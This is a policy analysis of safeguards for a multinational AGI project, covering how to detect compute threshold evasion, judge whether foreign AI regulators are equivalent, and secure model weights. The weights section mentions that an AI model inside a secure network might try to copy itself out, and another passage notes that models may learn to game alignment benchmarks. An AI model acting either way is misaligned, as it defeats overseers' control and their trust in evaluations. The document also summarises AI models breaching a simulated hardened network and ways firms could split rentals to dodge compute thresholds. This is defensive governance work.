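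Avellar and Grunewald give these checks a medium rating, which means that a sophisticated actor could find a way round them. Commercial databases of company ownership can be incomplete or out of date, and a check before the sale does not show what happens afterwards. Accredited auditors could confirm that the seller had done the checks, but they would depend partly on the seller to identify the customers large enough to need checking.

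A proxy might have no owner in C. Its link to the government could be a loan, a side contract or a director's family, none of which need appear in a company register. Inspectors would be more likely to detect the link if they could learn who paid the bills, who logged in and where the finished weights went.

Another option is to compare the customer's stated use with its line of business. A small biology laboratory that rented thousands of chips would deserve a closer look. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method's effectiveness as low, because a moderately well-funded cheat could set up or buy a company with a plausible reason to rent that many chips.

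The party that screens remote users may also have little reason to be strict. For example, a January 2026 Federal Register rule on chip sales to China requires the buyer to screen its own remote users and keep out unauthorised ones. If an AGI project relies on an applicant's companies to screen their own users, it should check their work.

### How much did each customer use?

A compute provisioning audit measures how much computing power a cloud company has supplied to each customer. The company calculates each customer's total operations from records of which chips the customer had and for how long. It checks the total against its bills and reports twice a year. Bills are useful evidence because customers tend to complain if they are charged for chips they did not use. However, a provider that wanted to help C's government could supply chips without billing for them.

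Suppose an AGI project required each computing provider to report any customer that used more than 10^26 operations on its hardware. A firm rents 10,000 H100s for 90 days from each of four providers. At 40% of peak speed, each provider supplies about 3×10^25 operations, so none has to report the firm, although the firm has used about 1.2×10^26 in total.

To catch this, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies share information, as banks do to detect fraud. If the firm used a different subsidiary for each rental, the cloud companies would also have to discover that all four subsidiaries had the same parent. The audit could then be no more reliable than the ownership search, which is consistent with the audit's medium rating.

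The audits would also flag some innocent customers. A company with a popular chatbot could pass 10^26 operations just by answering questions. Inspectors would then have to verify which workloads the chips had run, which is difficult.

Reports of large training jobs would be more specific. In 2024, by Belfield's account, American companies had to tell their government about frontier training runs and about large foreign cloud jobs in data centres they owned. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind these requirements. A later bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). A voluntary system seems much too weak for an AGI project, because a provider colluding with its customer would not report.

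Belfield also describes a way to test whether the reports are complete. An auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that fails to return a solution in time may be busy with an unreported run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the computation.

### Training across many sites and states

A firm could also rent a few chips at each of many sites and use them all for one training run, but the sites would have to keep their copies of the model synchronized. Sending a trillion-parameter model (two terabytes) would take around 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. Ordinary training shares updates after every step, often several times a minute, so the chips would be idle nearly all the time.

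The firm could avoid most of the waiting by letting each site train its own copy of the model for, say, a day before the sites combined their results. The 27-minute transfer would then take about 2% of the time. Researchers at Google DeepMind published a method of this kind, DiLoCo, in 2023. In tests on small language models, eight groups of chips matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. The efficiency loss in a frontier run is harder to estimate.

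The American rule counts computing power towards the threshold if it comes from one data centre or from "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities that share resources and work as a unified whole. But if a customer connects chips from two unrelated companies, each company sees only its own part, and both may be unaware of the link.

A firm could use 14 contracts, each just below the American threshold, to assemble about 10,000 H100s, enough to perform 10^25 operations in a month. To assemble 100,000, it would need more than 130 contracts. More contracts mean more bills, employees and ownership checks that could expose the arrangement, so splitting rentals this way seems a more serious threat to a limit of 10^25 than to one of 10^27.

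The contracts could be spread across a dozen countries, and no single country's records would show anything unusual. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* includes "large, decentralized collections of AI chips" among the things inspectors would have to rule out. Counting by location would hide such a collection, but a shared list of customers and their parent companies could reveal it. Belfield concedes that significant advances in distributed training would weaken the case for governing AI through computing power.

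### What host countries might refuse

Most of these checks need the cooperation of state A, which may have no interest in joining the AGI project. Its government might object to foreign inspectors on its territory, or to handing over records about its own citizens and companies. Cloud customers also have legitimate secrets. A competitor could infer from a company's total chip-hours alone that the company had begun training a new model.

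The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says it will look for host countries that tolerate evasion of its new rule, and may respond with import restrictions or further limits on chip exports. Nvidia has reportedly blocked shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries while it works out how to comply (TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026)).

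Malaysia has since advised data centres not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies on an American blacklist, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). Turning away seven named companies is a much smaller concession than opening every customer's records, so the advice is weak evidence that Malaysia would accept an AGI project's inspectors.

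An AGI project could ask for less, such as the anonymised usage reports Belfield suggests. These would protect customers but prevent inspectors from adding up one customer's rentals from several providers. Giving each corporate group a single code number to use with every provider would solve this. A's regulator could keep the names and disclose one only if that group's total passed an agreed limit. The inspectors would still have to trust the regulator to match companies to codes honestly, even though A might not want to lose a large customer.

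The project could also make the applicant, C, responsible for where its firms rent computing power. C would require them to rent only in states that allow the checks, and any large rental elsewhere would itself be a violation. A could still refuse inspectors, but it would lose C's business. The rule would not expose a well-hidden proxy, but if a rental did come to light, the founders could act without waiting for inspectors to work out what the chips had computed.

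## How can an applicant's AI oversight be judged equivalent?

A state can take responsibility for its companies only if it can control them. Before relying on an applicant's regulators, founders would need to know whether those regulators could find a dangerous model and stop its developer.

### The same rules or the same results

The simplest condition would require applicants to copy the project's rules. This is also the condition closest to O'Keefe's Chips for Peace. Assessors could compare the texts, and applicants would know exactly what to enact.

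But a copied law can work badly. Suppose the project requires a licence for any training run above 10^25 FLOP. One applicant adopts the rule word for word but leaves enforcement to three officials who cannot test a model. Another does not require licences, but its developers must give notice of every large run, and a well-staffed regulator can halt one. The second state is better protected, even though its rules differ from the project's.

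A finding of equivalence would let the second state in. It means that a foreign system protects as well as one's own, despite differing in form. But reaching that finding takes more judgement, which makes the result harder to predict and easier to skew in favour of a friendly state.

Some rules should probably be identical across states rather than just equivalent. If two states counted training operations differently, or required developers to report different incidents, developers could move to the more lenient state. Licensing, inspections and penalties could vary from state to state.

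### A test in four parts

A workable test would look at the law, the regulator's powers and independence, its technical capacity, and its record of enforcement.

| Part | Documents | Interviews | Sample cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duties | Statutes, exemptions, developers' safety frameworks | Lawyers for the regulator and for developers | A model that its developer uses only in-house; a model built for the army |
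| Powers and independence | Budgets, rules on appointing and dismissing the regulator's head | Present and former heads | A time when the regulator opposed a minister or a large company |
| Technical capacity | Staff lists, test reports, agreements on access to models | The people who run the tests, without their managers | A model with a known dangerous capability, which staff have to find |
| Record of enforcement | Inspection logs, incident reports, fines, court rulings | Developers and whistleblowers | Files that the assessors pick at random, including ones closed without action |

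A safety framework is a developer's written rules for testing dangerous capabilities and deciding what safeguards they require. Assessors could also ask for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a frontier run is acceptably safe. Belfield suggests that developers might have to submit one before such a run, just as operators of nuclear power plants have to submit safety cases. Following one safety case from submission to decision would show whether officials questioned it or just filed it.

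The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons tests the laboratories it relies on by sending them prepared samples, and a laboratory that fails to identify the chemicals can lose its designation. A similar test of an applicant's AI evaluators would be harder to build, because the assessors would need a model that they could safely lend out and whose dangerous capability they already understood.

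The enforcement record is likely to contain few cases. A country with two frontier developers might go years without a serious one, which could mean either that everyone obeyed or that nobody looked. One check is to compare countries. If a developer offered the same models in two countries but reported five incidents to one regulator and none to the other, the second regulator would need to explain the difference.

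Founders shouldn't average the four results, because the regulator stops a dangerous model only if all four steps succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 90% chance that the law covers the model, an 80% chance that the regulator can get access, a 70% chance that its staff recognise the danger, and a 60% chance that it then acts. The average is 75%, but if each figure already assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, the chance of stopping the model is about 30%. One very weak part should therefore be enough to refuse a finding of equivalence.

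### How the EU judges other countries' privacy laws

The European Commission can decide that a foreign country protects personal data adequately, which lets companies send data there without extra safeguards. The Commission studies the country's law, its regulator and its government's access to data, then drafts a decision. The European Data Protection Board, made up of national regulators, gives an opinion, and representatives of the member states vote on the draft. The Commission must review each decision at least every four years.

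The EU took about two years to recognize Japan's data protection as adequate, from the start of talks in January 2017 to January 2019. Japan kept its own law and added supplementary rules for data from Europe. South Korea waited until December 2021, partly because its data regulator was not independent enough at first and had to be reformed.

American companies had joined an earlier scheme, Safe Harbour, by certifying themselves. The EU's Court of Justice struck it down in October 2015, 15 years after the Commission approved it. The judges held that a foreign country's data protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. The country could use different means, but they had to work in practice. The case began after Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, revealed how US agencies were collecting data. The Commission approved a replacement, Privacy Shield, in 2016.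 The court struck that down in July 2020 because American surveillance went further than necessary and Europeans had no effective way to challenge it in court.

The Commission had therefore twice approved the same country on terms that its own court rejected. In both cases the problem was what the country's government could do, which is also what an AGI project would have most to fear. The court corrected these errors because one Austrian, Max Schrems, complained. An AGI project would have no such court unless its founders created one.

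### How Britain and Australia won licence exemptions

AUKUS is a security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2023 Congress told the State Department to decide within 120 days whether each partner's export controls were comparable to America's and whether each offered American exporters a similar exemption. If not, the department had to reassess every 120 days.

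The department first answered no, in April 2024. Both partners were tightening their rules, and on 15 August the department found both systems comparable. From 1 September, approved companies and agencies in the three countries could trade many defence goods without individual licences. The process took about eight months.

That is quick, but Australia's new criminal offences for passing on controlled technology had not yet taken effect. The department could judge the text of the law and Australia's general reputation, but had no record of the new offences being enforced. It limited its risk by keeping a list of excluded technologies that still need licences. But earlier defence trade treaties with both countries, signed in 2007, were little used, partly because they excluded so much.

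For an AGI project, the repeated deadline seems the most useful feature. An applicant that failed would know when it could try again.

### How governments grade each other on dirty money

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its reviews come closest to the four-part test, because they grade a country's law and its results separately:

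1. The country sends in its laws, along with statistics and cases that show how they work.
2. Experts from other governments compare the laws with the FATF's 40 recommendations.
3. The experts visit for about two weeks to question officials, police, prosecutors and banks.
4. They grade the law on each recommendation, from compliant to non-compliant, and grade effectiveness against 11 outcomes, from high to low.
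5. The FATF's members debate the draft, and the FATF publishes it.

A review can take up to 18 months. Countries with serious weaknesses may then go on a public "grey list" until they fix them.

The Financial Action Task Force reported in 2022 that about half of the 120 jurisdictions it had assessed had adequate laws for finding out who really owns a company, but only 9% were doing so effectively. If AI oversight followed the same pattern, project founders who read only applicants' statutes would approve several unsuitable states for every suitable one.

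Grades also go out of date. In 2016 the FATF rated the United States non-compliant on company ownership. It raised the grade in March 2024, after Congress required companies to report their owners to the Treasury. A year later the Treasury exempted all American companies from the requirement. An AGI project would need a way to reopen a finding as soon as an applicant changed its law.

### How today's AI laws would do

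Most of the governments with frontier AI rules or testing programmes in late 2026 would be founders under Forethought's plan, so an equivalence test would be awkward for some of the founders setting it. China and the EU members other than Germany and the Netherlands would be applicants.

| System | Legal duties | Powers and independence | Technical capacity | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP must test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect them from theft | The AI Office can demand information, test models and have them withdrawn, but is part of the Commission | Over 125 staff in 2025, only some of them working on model safety | Power to fine developers began in August 2026 |
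| California | Large developers of models above 10^26 FLOP must publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation; the law gives nobody power to block a model | The law creates no testing body | In force since January 2026 |
| South Korea | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life | The science ministry, which also promotes the industry; fines up to 30 million won (about $20,000) | A safety institute since 2024 | In force since January 2026, with no fines for at least a year |
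| China | Public AI services must pass a security assessment and register | The internet regulator can keep a service off the market, but answers to the Communist Party | Officials test models, chiefly for forbidden content | Long record on content, little public evidence on frontier risks |
| UK | Relies on agreements with developers | The AI Security Institute sits in a ministry and cannot compel access | Among the strongest government testers | No frontier statute to enforce |
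| US federal accord | Six companies have made voluntary pledges | No legal penalty for breaking a pledge | Depends on auditors that the companies hire | First deadlines at the end of December 2026 |

The EU comes closest to passing. It has the lowest threshold, and most of the 2026 Claude models that Kaplan describes would fall below the Californian and Korean thresholds. But the EU has been able to issue fines for only four months, so there is almost no evidence for judging it on the fourth part of the test.

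A bigger problem is that several of these systems apply mainly when a developer releases a model. China's registration rules cover services offered to the public, and the EU's AI Act covers models put on the European market. The project's main concern is a model that automates AI research, which a developer could use internally without ever releasing it. California addresses this better by requiring large developers to send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

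The EU and South Korean laws also exempt military work, so neither could be used to show that a government's own secret programme followed any rules.

China's regulator has strong powers and has used them often, though mostly for other purposes. China might not need a new system. It could add a short set of rules, as Japan did for European data, to cover internal use and dangerous capabilities. Making the regulator independent would be much harder, particularly if it were investigating a state-owned developer.

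The American accord is the furthest from being law. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports the deadlines that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic accepted in December. By the end of that month, each company is to set up an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

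### What a safety framework proves

A published framework proves that a developer has written down some rules, and outsiders can try to hold the developer to them. In California, a large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework or makes materially false statements about its compliance. The developer can still rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

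It is much harder to see whether staff follow the rules. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points to a more basic difficulty: companies do not yet make standardised safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, and good scores on alignment benchmarks may only mean that training taught the model to game them. An auditor could find that a company had followed every step of its framework and still not know whether the model was safe.

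Anthropic's reports on its own models show how far a public report can differ from what the company knows. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed less certainty, with a central estimate just under two and a higher figure described as plausible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public version was not false, but "roughly two" would have been more informative.

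METR (2026) reviewed the research-automation section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the section's conclusion, partly because of problems with a staff survey. Checking only whether Anthropic had published the report on time would not have revealed this.

### Evaluators inside the building

One way to observe an applicant's practice is to have outsiders work inside the company. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that they would have offices, access badges and company laptops, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same access.

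Anthropic has done part of this. Within a week it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, in which each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. On 15 October Anthropic said it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio as an evaluator and mentions early talks with several other organisations.

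The METR team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Сизов (2026) reports in the Ukrainian news article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic cannot veto publication but can require redactions in categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. Under the same terms, METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

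The first results came out on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, with the effort of about two and a half full-time people, and held about 15 interviews. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. They started on 12 August, a month before Amodei's promise, so the work was not solely a result of that promise.

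METR reached conclusions that Anthropic had not published, including the sort of disagreement founders would want to hear about. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Founders might not learn the reasons for the evaluators' judgement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to prevent confidential information from helping other developers. That reason is believable, and an applicant state would give the same one. Founders would then have to trust the evaluators or send their own people to read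 the full version under strict conditions.

Anthropic compares the arrangement with banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look slightly stronger than it is, because bank examiners work for a government that can punish the bank, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. Anthropic also chose its evaluators. For an equivalence test, the project should choose the evaluators, the applicant's law should guarantee their access, and the applicant should have no power to remove them over an unwelcome finding.

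With those changes, embedded evaluators could supply much of the evidence for the third and fourth parts of the test. They could watch a regulator's staff test a model and see what the developer did about the results. They would be less useful for detecting hidden sites.

### Political favours and exported laws

Founders could use a flexible test to admit friends and keep out rivals, and existing procedures give some grounds for this worry. The Commission had strong commercial reasons to keep data moving across the Atlantic, and it approved Privacy Shield within a year of losing in court. Congress chose Britain and Australia before anyone had assessed their export controls. Founders voting on a useful ally would find it hard to reject a favourable report.

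A strict test has the opposite fault, because it can make other countries adopt the founders' law. Australia, for example, created new offences, some covering the supply of technology to foreigners inside Australia, and its universities worried about the effect on research with foreign colleagues. Governments can also use a foreign standard as an excuse for harmful measures. The FATF has acknowledged that some countries misused its rules on terrorist financing to suppress legitimate charities. An AI rule about monitoring researchers could be abused in the same way.

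For an AGI project, favouritism seems a greater danger than rules that an applicant finds too foreign, because that applicant can stay outside or argue that its own method works as well. If the founders admit a friendly state whose regulator cannot stop a dangerous training run, people in every other country share the risk, and no court can correct the mistake.

The founders could make favours more visible by separating the assessment from the vote. Assessors from several states, including some non-members, would publish a grade for each of the four parts, leaving out any secrets. The founders could still admit a state with a poor grade, but would have to do so openly and give reasons. To limit how much of their own law they impose on applicants, they could let applicants propose another way of meeting any rule that did not need to be identical, and have the assessors test whether it worked.

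Each finding should also expire. The EU put an end date on its 2021 decisions about Britain, so the Commission had to justify them again to keep them in force. Without one, someone has to argue for withdrawing approval from an ally, which governments are usually slow to do.

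## What security must an entrant have before it receives model weights?

An applicant with excellent regulators could still lose the project's model to a thief. Founders can take back most privileges, but they can't take back a copy of the weights that a thief made or that an entrant secretly kept after leaving the project.

The founders might not know about the theft. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, pointed out in 2024 that a skilled attacker can copy weights without altering the original file. An entrant that has never reported a theft may therefore have missed one.

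### RAND's five levels

The usual scale for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. The report defines five security levels by the most capable attacker a developer could probably stop. A summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Typical measures |
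|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic precautions, such as strong passwords and prompt updates |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets | Good ordinary company security |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and disloyal employees | Few copies, all on monitored servers; few people with access; a programme to detect insider threats |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-backed hackers | Weights that stay encrypted outside secure hardware; only vetted code near them; strict physical security |
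| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | An isolated network, shielded buildings and physical limits on outgoing data |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of what the top security level would require. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to spend, a budget of up to $1 billion and skills well ahead of anything public. The network used to develop and run the models would have no outside connections. The weights would sit inside that network in "weight enclaves", each in a single building, where machines could run only tested and signed code.

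A physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave would still work if the other defences failed. At 10 gigabits per second, a thief could send out a trillion-parameter model in 27 minutes. At one megabit per second, it would take about six months, but the connection could still carry about 20,000 words of answers every second. A slow connection would also hinder training one model across several buildings. Thiergart and colleagues would have staff carry large transfers on encrypted drives.

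No leading developer seems to be close to SL5. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no company met even SL3. Developers do not publicly state their current levels, according to the FAR.AI talk *Security*. The group behind the draft standard wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, but this does not commit either company to meeting it.

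### A ladder of access

An entrant could benefit from a model without ever holding a usable copy of it. The founders could offer access in five steps.

| Step | What the entrant could do | What could leak | What founders could do after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use through an interface | Ask questions and build products | Answers, which a rival could use to train an imitation | Refuse requests or close the account |
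| A model that the project hosts in the entrant's country | The same, with sensitive data kept at home | The weights, if the government seized the site or an insider helped a thief | Erase the copy, if their staff acted in time |
| Encrypted weights on approved hardware | Run the model in its own data centre, within agreed limits | The weights, if the entrant broke into the hardware | Refuse to supply the next key |
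| One share of a split key | Help decide whether anyone may unlock the weights | The share, which is useless without enough others | Encrypt the weights again and issue new shares |
| A full copy | Run the model, retrain it, remove its safeguards or pass it on | Everything | Nothing that would recover the copy |

A provider keeps a lot of control over a model that others can use only through an interface. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company's model refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in tests designed to get round its safeguards. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. An entrant with a full copy of the model could train it to stop refusing.

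At the second step, the entrant's government controls the land where the project's machines sit, much as a foreign host would control chips in custody. At the third step, the entrant also has possession of the machines. Chip security features are supposed to keep the weights secret from the chips' owner, but Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial manufacturers do not claim to protect against physical attacks.

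RAND's security levels measure protection against thieves, so a site could meet SL5 and still offer no protection against the government that owns it. Before handing over a full copy of the weights, founders would need strong evidence of the entrant's security and separate reasons to trust its intentions.

Access can also reveal how the project builds its models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that some techniques can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. An entrant whose engineers work beside the project's staff might learn enough to improve its own models, even if the weights never leave the building.

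The required security level could depend on the model. The draft standard reserves SL5 for models above capability thresholds that the developer sets. The founders could likewise give an older model to an entrant with weaker security if its theft would do little harm.

### Splitting the key among founders

Forethought's plan would divide the encrypted weights among the founding members and require two-thirds of them to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights. If there were nine founders, six would have to agree.

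The founders would probably split only the key, which is far smaller than the weights. A standard method, published by the cryptographer Adi Shamir in 1979, encodes the key in a curve. If any two states should be able to unlock the weights, the curve is a straight line, and the key is the height at which it crosses the vertical axis. Each state receives a different point on the line. Any two states can combine their points to find the line and the key, but a single point reveals nothing about the key because a line through it could cross the axis at any height. If six states are required, the method uses a curve that takes six points to determine.

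This protects a locked model very well. If thieves had an independent 5% chance each year of stealing each founder's share, their chance of getting at least six of the nine in a year would be about one in 900,000. If each founder held a full copy instead, their chance of stealing at least one would be about 37%.

However, chips need the decrypted weights to answer questions, so a thief could attack a data centre running the model without needing the key shares. The founders would also have to combine their shares inside hardware they all trusted, or whoever assembled the key could keep it. A founder could not withdraw consent for a copy that had already left the enclave.

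The key would also follow a different rule from the treaty. Under Forethought's voting rules, releasing weights needs two-thirds of all votes, which gives the United States a veto. A six-of-nine key would open for any six founders, even without American consent. The founders could add a second key that only the United States held, but the United States could also use it to lock everyone else out.

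### The risk from each added site

If each site has an independent chance q of losing the weights in a year, the chance that at least one of n sites loses them is:

1 − (1 − q)^n

With a 5% chance at each site, the total grows quickly.

| Sites with a usable copy | Chance of a theft in one year | Chance over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 14% |
| 5 | 23% | 54% |
| 10 | 40% | 79% |

The 5% is invented, since nobody has published a reliable rate. By the formula, keeping the total yearly risk across ten sites at 5% would require a risk of about 0.5% at each site, a tenth of what would be acceptable if there were only one.

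One entrant with weak security could also undo much of the others' work, because a thief needs only one copy of the weights and a sensible thief will look for the easiest place to get it. If nine sites each have a 1% risk of theft, their combined risk is about 9%. Adding a tenth site with a 20% risk raises the total to 27%.

The calculation assumes that the risk of theft at each site is independent of the others. If ten sites used the same chips and software, one newly discovered flaw might expose them all. In the extreme case, where a single flaw exposes either every site or none, the yearly chance of a theft would stay at 5% however many sites there were. That would be little comfort to founders, because all the sites would fail together, leaving no safe one to fall back on.

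Other connections between sites increase the total risk. Attackers might get into a founder's network through an entrant's, or learn from a failed attack on one site how to enter the next. A new hacking tool could also raise the risk at every site at once.

### How an entrant could prove its security

No official standard yet exists for an entrant to meet. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends that NIST, the US standards agency, write voluntary standards based on RAND's levels. The paper addresses tampering as well as theft, because someone who can alter the weights might plant a hidden loyalty in the model.

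Governments already accredit buildings for secret work. An accrediting authority approves the design, inspects the finished building and gives permission to operate, which it can withdraw. The draft SL5 standard borrows much of its detail from American rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence. These rooms have shielding to block electromagnetic signals and, where safety codes allow, no windows. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if secret material is outside a locked container.

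The draft leaves accreditation to the company's own chief security officer or site manager. That would not work for an AGI project, whose founders would want their own accreditors. Applicants would also have to start early. Thiergart and colleagues stress that nobody can add these features to a finished data centre at short notice, and some depend on chip designs that take years to develop.

Staff vetting is harder to judge from outside. The draft sorts employees into five tiers and calls for interviews with the employee and their referees for the top two. Only people in the top tier could enter the most sensitive areas without an escort, and at least two of them would have to be present at all times. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help. A state could probably do better because it has police and intelligence records.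 But its vetting would favour people loyal to the state, who might copy the weights if their government ordered it. The project could reduce this risk by requiring one member of each pair to be its own employee.

Inspectors could check some of these measures fairly easily, for example by tracing the cables out of an enclave and measuring how much data the connection can carry. Software is much harder to inspect, so accreditors also hire people to attack it.

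A simulated attack is more informative when it succeeds than when it fails. If 30 independent attempts all failed, the true success rate could still be nearly 10%, at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 0.5% would take about 600 attempts, all unsuccessful. Even then, the result would apply only to the methods the testers had tried.

### Two AI models against a hardened network

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of its hardest simulated attack so far. The target, Zero Energy, was the network of a fictional company doing sensitive research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design. AISI and SpecterOps did not plant a way into the network, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

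Each model started with a computer that could reach the network, but no login. It had to recover an encoded administrator password that would give it control of the research computers.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive had expected the network to hold out for much longer.

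The conditions favoured the attackers in several ways, which Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, sets out:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking.
- The network had automatic protection on its machines, but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack.
- One of Windows' stronger defences was off because it did not work well in the simulation.
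- The software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer computers.

The network was also small, with no real users. AISI did not ask the models to steal terabytes of data unnoticed, which would be a separate obstacle for a weight thief. In other tests on real software and hardware, the older of the two successful models solved 39% of the hard challenges and none of the "Elite" ones (Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). The NCSC nevertheless wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

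For an AGI project, the result mainly affects certificates based on older assumptions about attackers. In 2024, RAND defined its security levels by which attackers a site could stop. A site that qualified for SL3 because it could stop a crime syndicate might not stop the same syndicate equipped with a 2026 model and a few hundred dollars, and would then no longer meet SL3 even though its defenses hadn't changed.

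Safeguards may keep the strongest models out of most criminals' hands for a while. But The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, trailed the leading closed ones by about seven months on an earlier AISI network test. If that gap held, criminals could have something like GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-2027, though AISI cautions that past gaps do not predict whether open models will match the latest advances. As of September, nobody had seen a matching rise in cyberattacks, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026).

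The SL5 draft should protect against an outside model better than the lower levels do, because its network is isolated and an attacker would first need a disloyal employee or a compromised component. But the draft, written in March 2026, expects developers to run AI models as researchers inside the network, and those models could be skilled hackers too. Thiergart and colleagues recognise that a model might try to copy itself out. Many of their defences against states would also help prevent this, but the draft does not yet include any designed specifically for it.

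The same models could improve accreditation. At $168 an attempt, 600 simulated attacks would cost about $100,000, so the project could attack a replica of an entrant's network whenever a stronger model appeared. The tests should include live defenders, and certificates should expire quickly. The project would still need human testers, because 600 runs of one model could all miss the same flaw.

### What agreements on classified information offer

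States already share secrets under formal agreements. Typically, the receiving state promises to protect the information about as well as the sender does, show it only to vetted people who need it, and ask before passing it on. Many agreements also let each side's security officials visit the other's facilities. Forethought chose the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as founders partly because they already have such agreements.

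The other four proposed founders are outside that group, and links between them can be fragile. Japan and South Korea signed an intelligence-sharing agreement in 2016. In 2019, during a trade dispute, South Korea announced it would end the agreement, then suspended the decision three months later. An AGI project could not let its inspectors' access to sites that hold the weights depend on disputes like this.

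The Manhattan Project is a more worrying precedent. American officials accepted Britain's assurance that it had vetted the scientists it sent, but one of them, Klaus Fuchs, gave the Soviet Union details of the atomic bomb's design. Congress ended most nuclear sharing with Britain in 1946, before Fuchs was exposed. The British scientists took home what they had learned, and Britain tested its own bomb in 1952. An AGI project should therefore vet an entrant's key staff itself and assume that they will keep what they learn if their country leaves.

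Agreements on classified information also work partly because governments can share a little at a time, and a spy who copies one file learns only what is in it. Weights are useful mainly as a complete set, so founders could not test an entrant by sharing a tenth of a model. They could share an older model first, but if the entrant protected it well, that would be only modest evidence that it would protect a more valuable one.

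### When the founders fall short themselves

An entrant could reasonably object that the founders were asking for security they lacked themselves. Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites RAND's finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop well-resourced states from stealing weights. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach the top security level, which suggests that the United States is still far from it.

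A government-backed project could probably protect its weights better than a company could, but Forethought acknowledges that having more participants may make this harder. Even founders with poor security would have a reason to be strict with entrants, because every extra copy adds to the risk. But that reason is weaker when the founders' own sites are the main source of risk. If the founders' only site had a 20% yearly risk, adding an entrant's site with a 5% risk would raise the total to 24%. Halving the risk at the founders' site would then lower the total to about 15%.

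## Should founding members accept the same checks as entrants?

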